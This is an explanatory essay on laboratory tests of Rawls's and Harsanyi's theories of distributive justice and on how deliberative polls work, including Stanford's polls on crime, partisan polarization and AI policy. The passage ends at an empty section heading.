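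Most citizens are in a similar position, since they live under rules that other people agreed on. Imagining an agreement may not be enough to motivate them. In *Distributive Justice in the Lab*, Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo (2020) compared people who used the veil as a private thought experiment with people who reached an actual agreement. They found that people needed an actual agreement in order to comply.

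## Do the results count against Rawls or Harsanyi?

The results count against the idea that ordinary people would choose the difference principle in something like Rawls's original position. They count less against Rawls's theory, because he was not predicting what ordinary people would do, and his later argument against an income floor does not depend on caution. They count even less against Harsanyi, because his theory is about utility and the groups were dividing income.

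Rawls and Harsanyi had each conjectured which principle impartial people would choose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer drew the stronger conclusion that both conjectures "proved wrong".

### From agreement in the laboratory to justice

Frohlich and Oppenheimer start from the premise that whatever people would accept unanimously under ideal impartiality is valid. Since the laboratory approximates those conditions, they infer that a principle that wins unanimous acceptance there has a claim to validity, and one that wins hardly any support is presumably invalid. They admit that both inferences have big loopholes. Participants might overlook something important, and a principle that does badly in one approximation might do better in another.

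Taken literally, the argument for validity supports too many principles. Ten groups unanimously chose to maximize the average, and the one group that chose the difference principle was also unanimous, so both principles would have a claim to validity. The floor constraint stands out because many more groups chose it. That is a good reason to take it seriously, but the difference is one of degree, and the argument includes no threshold for how many groups are enough.

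The fact that only one group in 81 chose the difference principle is also weaker evidence for rejecting it than it looks. About 10 percent of participants ranked it first when they read the booklet. The chance that five people picked at random from such a population all favour it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A principle can therefore have a fair number of supporters and almost never win a unanimous vote unless they persuade the others, which they did not do in these experiments.

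Other methods have found more support for Rawls's difference principle. In *Doing Rawls Justice*, Michelbach, Scott and colleagues (2003) asked people to rate nine income distributions for a society they did not belong to. The average income was $32,000, $42,000 or $55,000, and the richest fifth earned between two and nine times as much as the poorest fifth. A "considerable minority" rated the distributions as someone who puts the worst-off first would. Michelbach and colleagues also describe an earlier study, by Mitchell and others, in which people tended to prefer equality to efficiency when told that luck determined most incomes. Minority support is still weak for a principle that everyone is supposed to accept, but the level of support clearly depends on how researchers ask the question.

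### Real people and stipulated parties

Hare's complaint that Rawls's parties are replicas of Rawls explains why Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran experiments. Hare thought Rawls had withheld so much information from the parties that nobody could say what they would choose without using Rawls's own intuitions to fill in what was missing. Frohlich and Oppenheimer add that social scientists disagree about the general laws of economics and psychology that the parties are supposed to know.

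Real groups fill this gap with the values and beliefs of many people instead of one philosopher's, which is an improvement but doesn't remove the gap. The floors participants set varied with their politics, as one would expect if the conditions had left part of the answer open.

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) wanted to show that his principles were the only choice consistent with the full description of the original position. He said that this was not a conjecture about a psychological law. He aimed for "a kind of moral geometry", though he admitted that his own reasoning fell far short of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, the motivation of the parties is "philosophically stipulated". Students who know their own values and care about one another differ from those parties, so their choice of an income floor cannot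 refute a deduction about what the parties would do.

This defence depends on whether the description of the original position is justified. Rawls justified it partly by its results. It had to express conditions that people widely think reasonable and lead to principles that fit our considered judgments about justice, once we have adjusted the principles and judgments to each other. He called this state reflective equilibrium. He accepted that his principles would need revising if they conflicted with convictions that we would not give up under any foreseeable circumstances.

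Experiments can count against Rawls in this way, by providing evidence of people's convictions. Several groups objected to supporting people who could work but would not, and some participants thought those who contribute more deserve more. Rawls would have to answer these views if people still held them after full reflection, but a discussion of about twenty-five minutes among students is only weak evidence that they would.

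### What the laboratory left out

The experiments also omitted several features of the original position. Participants did not choose principles for basic liberties, so the results do not test the part of Rawls's theory that he considered most important. The experiments also lacked two of the three conditions under which Rawls had defended maximin. The sums were small, so nobody faced an outcome they could not accept, and participants knew that the draw for incomes was random, so they had a sound basis for estimating their chances.

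Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that critics should do more than point out that a laboratory falls short of the ideal; they should run experiments that come closer to it and see whether people choose differently. This demand is fair, and some researchers have tried to meet it.

Participants read a booklet that described a stricter difference principle than the one in Rawls's later work, under which nobody's income could rise unless the poorest gained too. Suppose three people earn 15, 20 and 30, and a new policy would raise the two higher incomes to 25 and 35 while leaving the lowest at 15. The booklet's version forbids this, but the policy meets Rawls's later condition because the better-off do not gain to the detriment of the worse-off.

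However, some of the wording favoured Rawls. The standard booklet opened by telling participants that lifetime income is partly the result of "genetic and social accidents", which is close to Rawls's reason for not letting talent and family background determine who gets what. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also say they had not expected the floor constraint to win. They thought groups would probably invent a rule combining a floor with a range constraint, so they had no reason to steer people toward a floor alone.

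### Rawls's case against an income floor

Rawls knew that people would find a guaranteed minimum attractive. In *A Theory of Justice* he discussed mixed conceptions, which keep his principle of equal liberties but replace all or part of his second principle. The one closest to the laboratory result replaces the difference principle with average utility, subject to a social minimum. Rawls conceded that such views are much harder to argue against than utilitarianism, since they already protect liberty. He said that accepting one of them would still achieve his aim of finding an alternative to classical utilitarianism. So if the groups' choice of a floor is correct, Rawls would have to give up the difference principle but could keep much of the rest of his theory.

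Rawls's main objection was that a mixed conception does not specify how high to set the minimum. People who use one adjust the minimum until the result seems reasonable, and they cannot explain why they stopped there. Rawls suspected that some of them might be following the difference principle without realizing it. He also thought the difference principle was easier to apply, because it requires only identifying the worst-off and what would improve their prospects. A principle of average utility requires comparing gains and losses across people, and powerful people can exploit the vagueness of such comparisons.

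The laboratory discussions give some reason to doubt Rawls's suspicion that people who choose a floor are unknowingly following the difference principle. If they were, they would keep raising the floor until raising it further left the poorest with less. Many participants wanted to stop for other reasons, such as what high earners deserve. Rawls later gave up the suspicion, after the philosopher Jeremy Waldron pointed out that one can set a minimum by what people need for a decent life, without relying on the difference principle.

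Rawls reworked his case in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), where he called average utility with a social minimum "restricted utility" and treated it as the strongest rival to the difference principle. He set aside arguments from probability and relied mainly on reciprocity and stability. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) explains and criticizes the argument from reciprocity. To illustrate the argument's structure with an invented example, suppose society consists of two groups of equal size, taxes on high earners can be higher or lower, and a decent life requires an income of 15.

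| Tax policy | Less advantaged | More advantaged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Difference principle | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Restricted utility | 16 | 44 | 30 |
| Best for the more advantaged | 12 | 46 | 29 |

Everyone is poor when taxes make incomes equal, because nobody gains by training or working harder. As taxes fall, the less advantaged and the more advantaged both gain until they reach 20 and 30 respectively. If taxes fall further, the more advantaged gain only at the expense of the less advantaged. Rawls argued that free and equal citizens would start from equal division and, for this reason, agree to stop at 20 and 30.

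Otsuka objects that restricted utility also makes both groups better off than equal division does. Incomes of 20 and 30 look special only because Rawls starts from equality and lowers taxes step by step, treating each step as the new benchmark. But a society can compare equal division with any tax rate directly. If it first accepts restricted utility over equal division, the more advantaged would lose 14 in a later move to the difference principle so that the less advantaged could gain 4, so that move would not benefit everyone either. Otsuka still thinks reciprocity can support the difference principle, but only in a more personal form, which considers whether particular people are worse off than they could have been.

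This objection seems right. Mutual benefit rules out equal poverty, but it doesn't settle how to divide the gains. Reaching the difference principle also requires the idea that the claims of those with less come first, and most participants did not give those claims absolute priority.

The argument from stability is easier to test. Under restricted utility, the less advantaged must accept less over their whole lives so that others can have more, and Rawls thought this was too much to expect of them. To accept it willingly, they would have to sympathize strongly with people richer than themselves, and he thought sympathy a weaker motive than the tendency to return benefits. A minimum that covers basic needs might keep them from rebelling, but they might still withdraw from public life and feel that society's principles were not theirs. Rawls acknowledged that the two minimums might be much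 the same in practice.

In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions with paid work, low earners who had helped choose the rule did not withdraw. They stayed about as satisfied as before and produced more. This is mildly encouraging for an income floor, but the work was only twelve minutes of correcting spelling, which is too short to show how people would feel about their place in society after thirty years. None of those groups worked under the difference principle, so nobody knows whether their low earners would have been more committed to it.

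### What the floor means for Harsanyi

Few groups chose to maximize average income, but Harsanyi's principle is to maximize average utility. Someone who follows it may prefer a lower average income, depending on how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises.

The four distributions in the booklet's sample problem show the difference. Each entry in the lower two rows is the guaranteed income that Harsanyi's chooser would value exactly as much as an equal chance of being anyone in that society.

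| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |
| Each doubling of income adds the same utility | $19,720 | $18,890 | $19,470 | $17,960 |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the one before | $18,630 | $18,610 | $19,100 | $17,860 |

If every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, distribution 1 is still the best, though by a smaller margin. If each doubling adds only half as much as the previous one, distribution 3 is the best. A group that maximized the average with a floor of $13,000 or $14,000 would also choose distribution 3, so an observer could not tell from that choice whether its members had rejected Harsanyi's principle or applied it.

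The reply is less convincing if participants were thinking about the cash they would take home. An extra dollar is worth about as much to a student who has earned $1 as to one who has earned $2, so a self-interested participant should have maximized the average. But the transcripts suggest that most participants were not thinking about the cash, since most groups talked about yearly incomes in a society. At that scale, an extra dollar is worth less to someone who has more, so the results count against Harsanyi only if one assumes that participants were choosing with the cash in mind.

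The economists Roger Howe and John Roemer predicted in 1981 that moderately cautious people behind a veil would choose an income floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think the prediction was right but the reasoning was wrong, because they found no apparent link between participants' attitudes to risk and their wish for a safety net. If so, participants were doing more than insuring themselves, which is all Harsanyi's self-interested chooser would do. By contrast, *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*, a laboratory study of redistribution, reports that most people seemed to want insurance against bad luck, as Harsanyi's chooser would, while a smaller group proposed levels of redistribution that self-interest could not explain.

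### Making the worst outcome matter

Rawls's parties are choosing the means they will need to carry out their plans in life, whereas participants in a laboratory are choosing over a few dollars. In *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, Teng, Wang and Yang tried to recreate these stakes with an experiment in which an unlucky participant could lose a tool needed for later work.

They began with Schildberg-Hörisch's division task, in which half of any transfer is lost, but used 240 points instead of 12 euros, so an equal split left each person with 80 points. The participants, students in Taiwan, chose a division before they knew which person they would be. They then had two minutes to move sliders on a screen to exactly the halfway point, earning 30 points for each success. The tool displayed each slider's position as a number. In practice rounds, they completed an average of 12.7 sliders with the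 tool and 5.6 without it.

In one version, participants kept the tool only if they received at least 75 points, so both people could keep it only if they split the points equally. In this version, 33 of 61 participants (54 percent) chose the equal split, which the difference principle requires. When everybody kept the tool regardless of their points, 10 of 70 (14 percent) chose it, almost the same share as in Schildberg-Hörisch's experiment.

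Teng and colleagues take this as support for Rawls, but the equal split was also the best choice by other standards. Using the average scores, the possible totals were:

| Points needed to keep the tool | Division | First person's total | Second person's total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 240 and 0 | 621 | 169 | 395 |
| 75 | 80 and 80 | 461 | 461 | 461 |
| 35 | 160 and 40 | 541 | 421 | 481 |
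| 35 | 80 and 80 | 461 | 461 | 461 |

When the tool required 75 points, the equal split gave the worst-off more and produced the highest average. Anyone who followed Rawls or Harsanyi, or who cared only about their own expected earnings, should have chosen it, but surprisingly, nearly half of the participants did not.

The version with a threshold of 35 points is a better test. A division of 160 and 40 let both people keep the tool and gave a higher average than the equal split of 80 each, which the difference principle still required. Teng and colleagues found that expected utility helped explain people's choices and that the equal split had no additional appeal. Once people could protect the worst-off position from serious loss, they showed no special wish to raise it as far as possible. This pattern is closer to what the groups in Maryland and Manitoba chose than to the difference principle,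 although only 21 percent picked the division of 160 and 40.

A second set of experiments had no threshold and made the loss less severe. Participants divided margins of error, which allowed a slider to count even if it was slightly off. A generous margin for one person and none for the other would produce an average of 12.1 completed sliders, with only 2.8 for the unlucky person. Equal margins would produce 11.6 for both, lowering the average by about 4 percent but giving the worst-off person about four times as much. Even so, only 14 of 40 people (35 percent) chose equal margins. When the choice affected only money, 8 of 38 (21 percent) did, and the difference between the two groups could well be chance.

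The share also varied widely with the procedure. It fell to 14 percent when the same choice divided both margins and money, and rose to 66 percent among people who had already made a choice about money alone, so no single figure is a reliable estimate of how many people would follow the difference principle when the stakes are moderate.

Overall, these experiments support one part of Rawls's reasoning, that people pay more attention to the worst position when ending up in it would deprive them of something they need. This is a good argument against maximizing the average regardless of the consequences for the worst-off, but a weak one against an income floor, which also protects people from that kind of loss.

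### Hiding the odds

In *The Prince and the Pauper*, Leong (2014) gave 195 people an unpaid questionnaire that stated no odds, to avoid assuming Harsanyi's equal chances. Respondents imagined being one of two identical twins separated at birth, one raised rich and the other poor. By accident, the twins get a chance to exchange positions, and respondents said whether the exchange would be fair.

When they did not know which twin they were and had no odds to go on, 60 percent said that it would be. Only 16 percent said so when they were certain of being the rich twin, compared with 72 percent when they were certain of being the poor one. Hiding people's positions therefore reduced self-serving answers even without stated probabilities. But one twin is rich and the other poor whether or not they exchange places, so the difference principle and the rule of maximizing the average both rank the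 two outcomes equally.

Leong also asked how the twins should divide $1 million, but only after telling respondents the odds of being each twin. When the odds were equal, 34 percent chose an even split and 40 percent wanted to give $800,000 to the poor twin. Since every division had the same total, anyone who was cautious or cared most about the worst-off should have chosen the even split. Many respondents may instead have wanted to compensate the poor twin for the past, which is a reasonable view of justice, but neither Rawls's chooser nor Harsanyi's would reason that way.

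Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt (2019), in *The role of ignorance in the emergence of redistribution*, used real money. Participants chose one of several distribution rules to live under, then made investments that were more productive for some people than for others. When they chose, they had full, partial or no information about their own productivity. They favoured more redistribution when uncertain than when fully informed. In an earlier version, *Strategic Choices for Redistribution and the Veil of Ignorance* (2013), the researchers reported that the degree of uncertainty mattered less than their theory predicted. Some people joined societies without redistribution however little they knew about their own productivity.

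These choices were partly strategic. The amount a group can share depends on who joins, so people who like redistribution may still avoid a group that redistributes if they expect the most productive people to join another. Rawls's parties cannot leave for another group, and they have to agree. Neither study had people choose between the difference principle and an income floor without knowing the odds, the comparison that would matter most for Rawls.

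### What public opinion can contribute

Even if better experiments confirmed that nearly everyone prefers an income floor in nearly every version of the original position, philosophers would still disagree about what followed. David Miller argued in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999) that a theory of justice should rest partly on evidence of how ordinary people understand justice. His theory has separate principles of need, desert and equality, and Michelbach and colleagues class it with the pluralist views that Rawls rejected. The laboratory discussions fit Miller's theory well, since participants kept weighing what poor people need against what workers have earned.

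In an article on public opinion and political philosophy from the same year, Adam Swift wrote that such evidence can give philosophers ideas and objections they had not considered, and can show which principles a society could realistically put into practice. But he rejected the stronger view that popular belief helps to make a principle of justice correct, because a belief can be widespread and wrong. He also warned that people may reach the same judgment about a distribution from different principles, as participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment could have done.

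Swift's position is more convincing, because the number of people who hold a view is not itself a reason for it. Miller can reply that philosophers also begin from judgments about cases, and that there is no obvious reason to trust theirs alone. That is a good reason to study what other people think and why, but it supports giving more weight to their arguments than to their votes. On this view, the recorded objections to supporting people who choose not to work challenge Rawls more than the 63 groups' votes for a floor do.

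## How does a deliberative poll work, and how far does opinion move?

A deliberative poll asks a random sample of people the same questions before and after a few days of study and discussion. Support for some proposals has risen or fallen by more than 30 percentage points, while overall support for others has hardly changed even though many participants changed their answers.

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed deliberative polling in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation. Researchers have since run more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and other jurisdictions, according to *What is Deliberative Polling?* from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs.

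He was responding to a weakness of ordinary polls. People have little reason to study public issues when their opinion is one among millions, but many answer anyway when a pollster calls. The political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same questions two years apart and found a pattern suggesting that many were answering more or less at random.

### From the first survey to the second

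Pollsters first draw a random sample and survey it on the issue. They then invite the respondents to the event, often paying their travel expenses and a small fee. This order lets the pollsters check whether those who come differ from those who decline.

Participants receive briefing materials that set out the main proposals, with arguments for and against each. Fishkin (2018) explains that an advisory committee representing different points of view prepares the agenda and the materials. At the event, organizers assign participants at random to small groups, each with a moderator trained not to reveal any opinion. The groups discuss the proposals and agree on questions, which they then put to panels of experts or politicians who disagree with one another.

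At the end, each participant fills in the original questionnaire again in private. The groups never vote or write a joint recommendation. Unlike Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, which had to settle on one rule, participants can disagree as much at the end as at the start.

Where possible, a control group also answers both questionnaires without attending. If opinion shifts because of something in the news, the control group's opinions should shift too.

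### What the public would think

The first deliberative poll took place in Britain in 1994. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell write in *Considered Opinions*, their article about it, that the method is meant to show what people *would* think if they had more information and thought harder about the issue. An ordinary poll shows what they already think, however little they know or have thought about it.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab writes that the changes in opinion represent the conclusions the public would reach if people had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged. Luskin and colleagues claim only that participants become more like ideal citizens. They argue that a few weeks of reading and a weekend of discussion cannot make up for a lifetime of inattention, and therefore suggest that the direction of a change may matter more than the final figure. If support for a policy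 falls from 60 to 50 percent, that is evidence that a better-informed public would like the policy less, but not that exactly half would support it.

The weaker version is easier to defend, but it still assumes that opinion would keep moving the same way as people learned more. Luskin and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out a reversal. For example, a person might turn against prison after learning what it costs, then turn back after learning what the alternatives cost.

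### Net and gross change

A small net change can hide a much larger gross change because switches in opposite directions cancel out, as the rankings in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions showed. In this invented example, 100 people say, before and after an event, whether they favour a proposal.

| | Favour after | Neither after | Oppose after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour before | 40 | 5 | 10 | 55 |
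| Neither before | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Oppose before | 8 | 4 | 18 | 30 |
| **Total after** | 53 | 14 | 33 | 100 |

Support fell only two points, from 55 to 53, but 37 people changed position. Of these, 18 switched sides and the other 19 moved into or out of the middle.

Luskin and colleagues use the distinction to test two arguments that public ignorance does little harm. The first is that people use shortcuts to arrive at the opinions they would hold if well informed. If so, informing them should produce little gross change. The second is that individuals make mistakes but the mistakes cancel out, so the public as a whole has much the same opinions as an informed public would. In that case there could be a lot of gross change but hardly any net change. A large net change counts against both arguments.

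Gross change is harder to interpret, because some people switch without any discussion, as they did when Frohlich and Oppenheimer imposed a rule. Researchers need a control group to find out how much of the switching in a deliberative poll would have happened without discussion.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) ask in *Beyond Polarization* whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom or moves everyone's opinions in parallel. If every participant rated a proposal one point lower after deliberating, gross change would be 100 percent, but the same people would still be its strongest supporters and opponents.

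### Crime in Britain, 1994

On 15 April 1994, 301 people from across Britain met in Manchester to spend a weekend discussing crime. Interviewers had first surveyed 869 people, 74 percent of the original sample, so the 301 participants made up roughly a quarter of that sample. The participants were similar to the people who stayed at home, but 14 of 102 comparisons between the two groups showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about five. Before the weekend, participants were 7 to 11 points more likely to know the answer to five of the eight factual questions.

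Participants spent five and a half hours in small groups, three hours questioning experts, and two hours questioning members of parliament from the three main parties. There were 49 policy questions, so the small groups had less than seven minutes for each, though many overlapped.

Average opinion changed significantly on 35 of the 52 items, 49 of which were about policy and three about debatable questions of fact. The table gives some of the averages on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest agreement. The last column gives the share of participants who changed sides, including those who moved into or out of the middle.

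| Proposal | Before | After | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | 47% |
| Give stiffer sentences generally | 4.18 | 3.79 | 34% |
| Give all murderers a life sentence | 4.33 | 3.99 | 25% |
| Keep the right to silence under police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 | 43% |
| Let first-time child burglars off with a warning | 3.24 | 3.60 | 44% |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 | 30% |
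| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 | 21% |
| Make life sentences last for life | 4.48 | 4.45 | 14% |

The fall of 0.49 on sending more offenders to prison was the largest net change on any of the five-point scales. It is larger than it looks. Luskin and colleagues point out that a shift of a whole point would be nearly impossible, because many people start in the middle of the scale or already hold the view they would have if informed, and some people's changes always cancel out other people's.

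Luskin and colleagues report that participants became somewhat less punitive but not lenient. When asked to pick the three most effective ways of reducing crime from a list of six, participants gave much less weight than before to reducing unemployment and poverty (down from 3.10 to 2.35 on a scale from 1 to 4) and more to moral guidance in schools (up from 1.74 to 2.19). Their opinions therefore did not simply move to the left.

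The average answers to the last three items in the table stayed about the same, but many participants changed their individual answers. On the death penalty, 42 percent gave a different answer the second time, and 21 percent changed sides. On ending the presumption of innocence, the average went from 2.66 to 2.64, while 36 percent changed sides, half of them switching between agreement and disagreement. Across all the items for which Luskin and colleagues report gross change, about half of participants changed their answer and three in ten changed sides.

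Four true-or-false questions tested what participants knew about the legal system, and the average score rose from 53 to 71 percent. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 percent. The share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20 to 58 percent. Participants did slightly worse on whether British courts could impose the death penalty, with 85 percent right before and 80 percent after. Knowledge of British politics in general did not improve.

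These gains are large, but four questions are a weak measure of how much someone knows about crime. The two facts participants learned best both suggest that Britain was already locking up a lot of people, so we can't tell much from the test about whether they learned equally well from the other side.

Luskin and colleagues doubt that outside events caused the changes, because nothing obvious had happened in the news. That is a reasonable defence of the net changes, since the weekend is the most likely explanation for a consistent shift away from prison. It is a weaker defence of the gross changes, because without a control group nobody can tell how many of the people who switched on the death penalty had reconsidered it and how many would have answered differently on any other day.

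### America in One Room, 2019

A much larger poll, America in One Room, did have a control group. In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas for a long weekend, while another 844 answered the same questions without attending (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). Both groups rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

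Fishkin and colleagues wanted to know whether discussion would bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. There was good reason to expect the opposite, since people tend to argue against evidence they dislike, and groups that lean one way often become more extreme as they talk. The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15 percent of one party had chosen 0, at least 15 percent of the other had chosen 10, and most members of each party who took a position leaned toward their party's end of the scale.

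The table shows the average ratings for some of these proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
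| Create a savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Some shifts were very large. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democratic support for savings bonds that children could spend on education or other essentials at 18 fell from 62 to 21 percent.

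The gap between the parties narrowed significantly on 18 of the 26 proposals, and both parties ended up in favour of the trade agreement. The control group's opinions hardly changed. After accounting for those small changes, Fishkin and colleagues counted 20 proposals on which deliberation had brought the parties significantly closer or to the same side.

Democrats and Republicans did not both move toward each other by a significant amount on any of the 26 proposals. Usually they moved in the same direction and one moved further, or one moved and the other stayed put. On refugees, Republicans moved toward the Democrats' position while Democrats moved further from the Republicans' original one. On the minimum wage and the savings bonds, Democrats became much less supportive and Republicans became even more opposed. This pattern suggests that participants were not just compromising, and it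 fits the idea that they were responding to arguments. It would also fit a briefing or a panel that favoured one side, though different proposals moved in different political directions, so the bias would have to vary from topic to topic.

Opinion on several proposals barely moved. Each party's average changed by less than a quarter of a point on taxing capital gains like wages and on repealing the estate tax. The gap between the parties on the Green New Deal grew slightly, though not significantly. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that were less polarized to begin with.

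Participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved inward on all 26 proposals. This was almost bound to happen, since people at the end of a scale can only move inward. The comparison with the control group is more informative, because people at the extremes there had the same room to move. On all 26 proposals, the distance between the two extremes shrank significantly more among participants than in the control group.

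Participants also felt less hostile toward the other party. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. In the control group, both ratings fell by less than a point. These are large changes for one weekend, though members of both parties still rated their own party far higher, at 66 or above on average.

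### Pennsylvania, 2025

In June 2025, the lab and its partners repeated the format with 175 registered Pennsylvania voters, who met in Philadelphia, and a control group of 502. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) summarizes the results. The table shows the percentage of participants in favour.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Give Taiwan military support if China invades | 35% | 69% |
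| Give more visas to low-skilled workers | 25% | 50% |
| Fund community land trusts for affordable housing | 66% | 44% |
| Raise defence spending by 5 percent a year | 44% | 29% |
| Set term limits for state legislators | 78% | 78% |
| Replace the Affordable Care Act with grants to states | 28% | 28% |

The summary does not include changes in the control group's answers, so these figures include any shift that would have happened anyway. Such a shift is unlikely to explain a doubling of support for defending Taiwan within a few days. Smaller changes are less certain. Support for wider access to school vouchers rose from 29 to 40 percent, which was not statistically significant in a sample of this size. Support for protecting people brought to the US illegally as children also rose by 11 points, from 45 to 56 percent, and that change was significant. The results may differ because more people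 switched in opposite directions on vouchers. A net shift of 11 points is stronger evidence of a real change when nearly everyone who switched went the same way.

Fishkin said afterwards that the voters had "moved closer together on many of the most divisive issues". On Taiwan, the gap between the parties shrank from 12 points to 3. But on visas for low-skilled workers, support rose from 41 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 9 to 29 percent among Republicans, so the gap grew from 32 points to 40. On grants for rural hospitals to hire doctors and nurses, the gap grew from 6 points to 25, because Democrats became more favourable and Republicans less so. The savings bonds for newborns lost support again, but only from 57 to 50 percent among Democrats.

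Fishkin's latest full account of what the method shows, *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* (2025), draws on 150 polls to argue that deliberation can clarify what the public wants and reduce political division, according to the lab's summary. Political Science Now's *Author Meets Critics* adds the condition that deliberation would have to be frequent and widespread enough. Fishkin and his colleagues have claimed since the beginning that deliberation can clarify what the public wants. The claim about division concerns the effects of taking part. A poll could clarify what the public wants without reducing division, since informed people may disagree more than uninformed ones, as they did on some issues in the Pennsylvania poll.

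### Online polls with automated moderators

Recent polls have often taken place over video, with software instead of a human moderator. The Stanford platform manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people to talk, intervenes if someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda. It also helps each group write its questions for the experts.

Several of these polls have been about AI. In November 2025, 503 people in the US and India used the platform to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They were cautious about giving agents medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final step, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). A month earlier, 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. That poll had control groups of 273 and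 67, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

Another poll in November 2025 asked 319 Americans about glasses with a built-in AI assistant. Meta, which sells such glasses, organized it with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. The table shows some of the average ratings from the lab's report (2026), on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Statement | Average rating | In favour | No opinion |
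|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses should always be processing my surroundings and decide what to capture | 3.1 → 2.4 | 18% → 16% | 13% → 4% |
| I should control when they process and capture | 7.9 → 8.6 | 73% → 86% | 10% → 2% |
| Workplaces and schools should set the rules on their premises | 6.5 → 7.8 | 63% → 80% | 7% → 2% |
| People should decide for themselves in public | 6.8 → 7.1 | 59% → 68% | 11% → 2% |
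| Governments should decide the rules in public | 4.1 → 4.3 | 32% → 39% | 11% → 3% |

The first three averages changed significantly and the last two did not. But support for each of the last two statements rose by at least 7 points, even though the statements point in different directions. Most of this increase probably came from people who had no opinion at first and formed one during the event. So some apparent persuasion in a deliberative poll is people making up their minds for the first time. That still counts as learning what the public would think, but it is different from finding that people were wrong about what they wanted.

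The lab compared participants with a control group only on their answers before the event, so the report does not show how much opinion would have shifted without the event. Answering the same questions twice may make people more willing to give an opinion, even without any discussion.

Participants learned more about what AI terms mean than about how AI works. The share who could pick out an accurate description of "frontier AI", the most advanced systems, rose from 51 to 79 percent. The share who knew what it means for a language model to hallucinate rose from 38 to 55 percent. But only 47 percent could say how AI models learn, up from 40, and just 13 percent knew what kind of data language models use, about the same as before.

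## What moves opinion in a deliberative poll?

Participants seem to change their minds largely because they learn something, especially on issues they knew little about. In mixed groups with moderators, social pressure has less effect than critics expected. There is much less evidence on whether the organizers' choice of materials and experts steers the result.

The cause of a change in opinion matters because researchers treat a considered opinion as evidence of what people would think if they knew more and thought harder. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, describes deliberation as exchanging reasons, considering evidence and staying open to changing one's mind. Learning a relevant fact, thinking privately or hearing a good argument from another participant may bring someone closer to that better-informed opinion, while wanting to fit in or reading a briefing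 that left out the best objection may move them away from it.

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) call the target a full-consideration attitude, the one a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Nobody ever observes this attitude, as they admit, so researchers can't check directly whether participants moved toward it and have to look at what made them move.

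### Information and private thought

The best-known evidence that private thought moves opinion comes from a citizens' jury, a small panel that hears evidence on a question and then discusses it. In 2000, its twelve members spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road in the tropical far northeast of Australia. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek 2007) lists the jurors' five options, which ranged from closing the road and restoring the land to surfacing it with bitumen.

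In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer report that jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They argue that much of deliberation happens inside people's heads and that theorists have paid too much attention to talk.

There were only twelve jurors, and they received the information before the discussion. Those who were ready to change their minds may have done so as soon as they learned something, leaving less change for the discussion to produce. The jurors also knew they would have to discuss the road, which may have made them think harder about the evidence.

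In *Deliberation in the wilderness*, Niemeyer argues more specifically that, before the same jury met, symbolic arguments from political interests had divided people who shared an underlying concern for the environment. He thinks the jurors moved away from those arguments as much as toward an ideal. If he is right, the information phase helped jurors see past slogans, which is a good reason for an opinion to change.

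### Two topics in two orders

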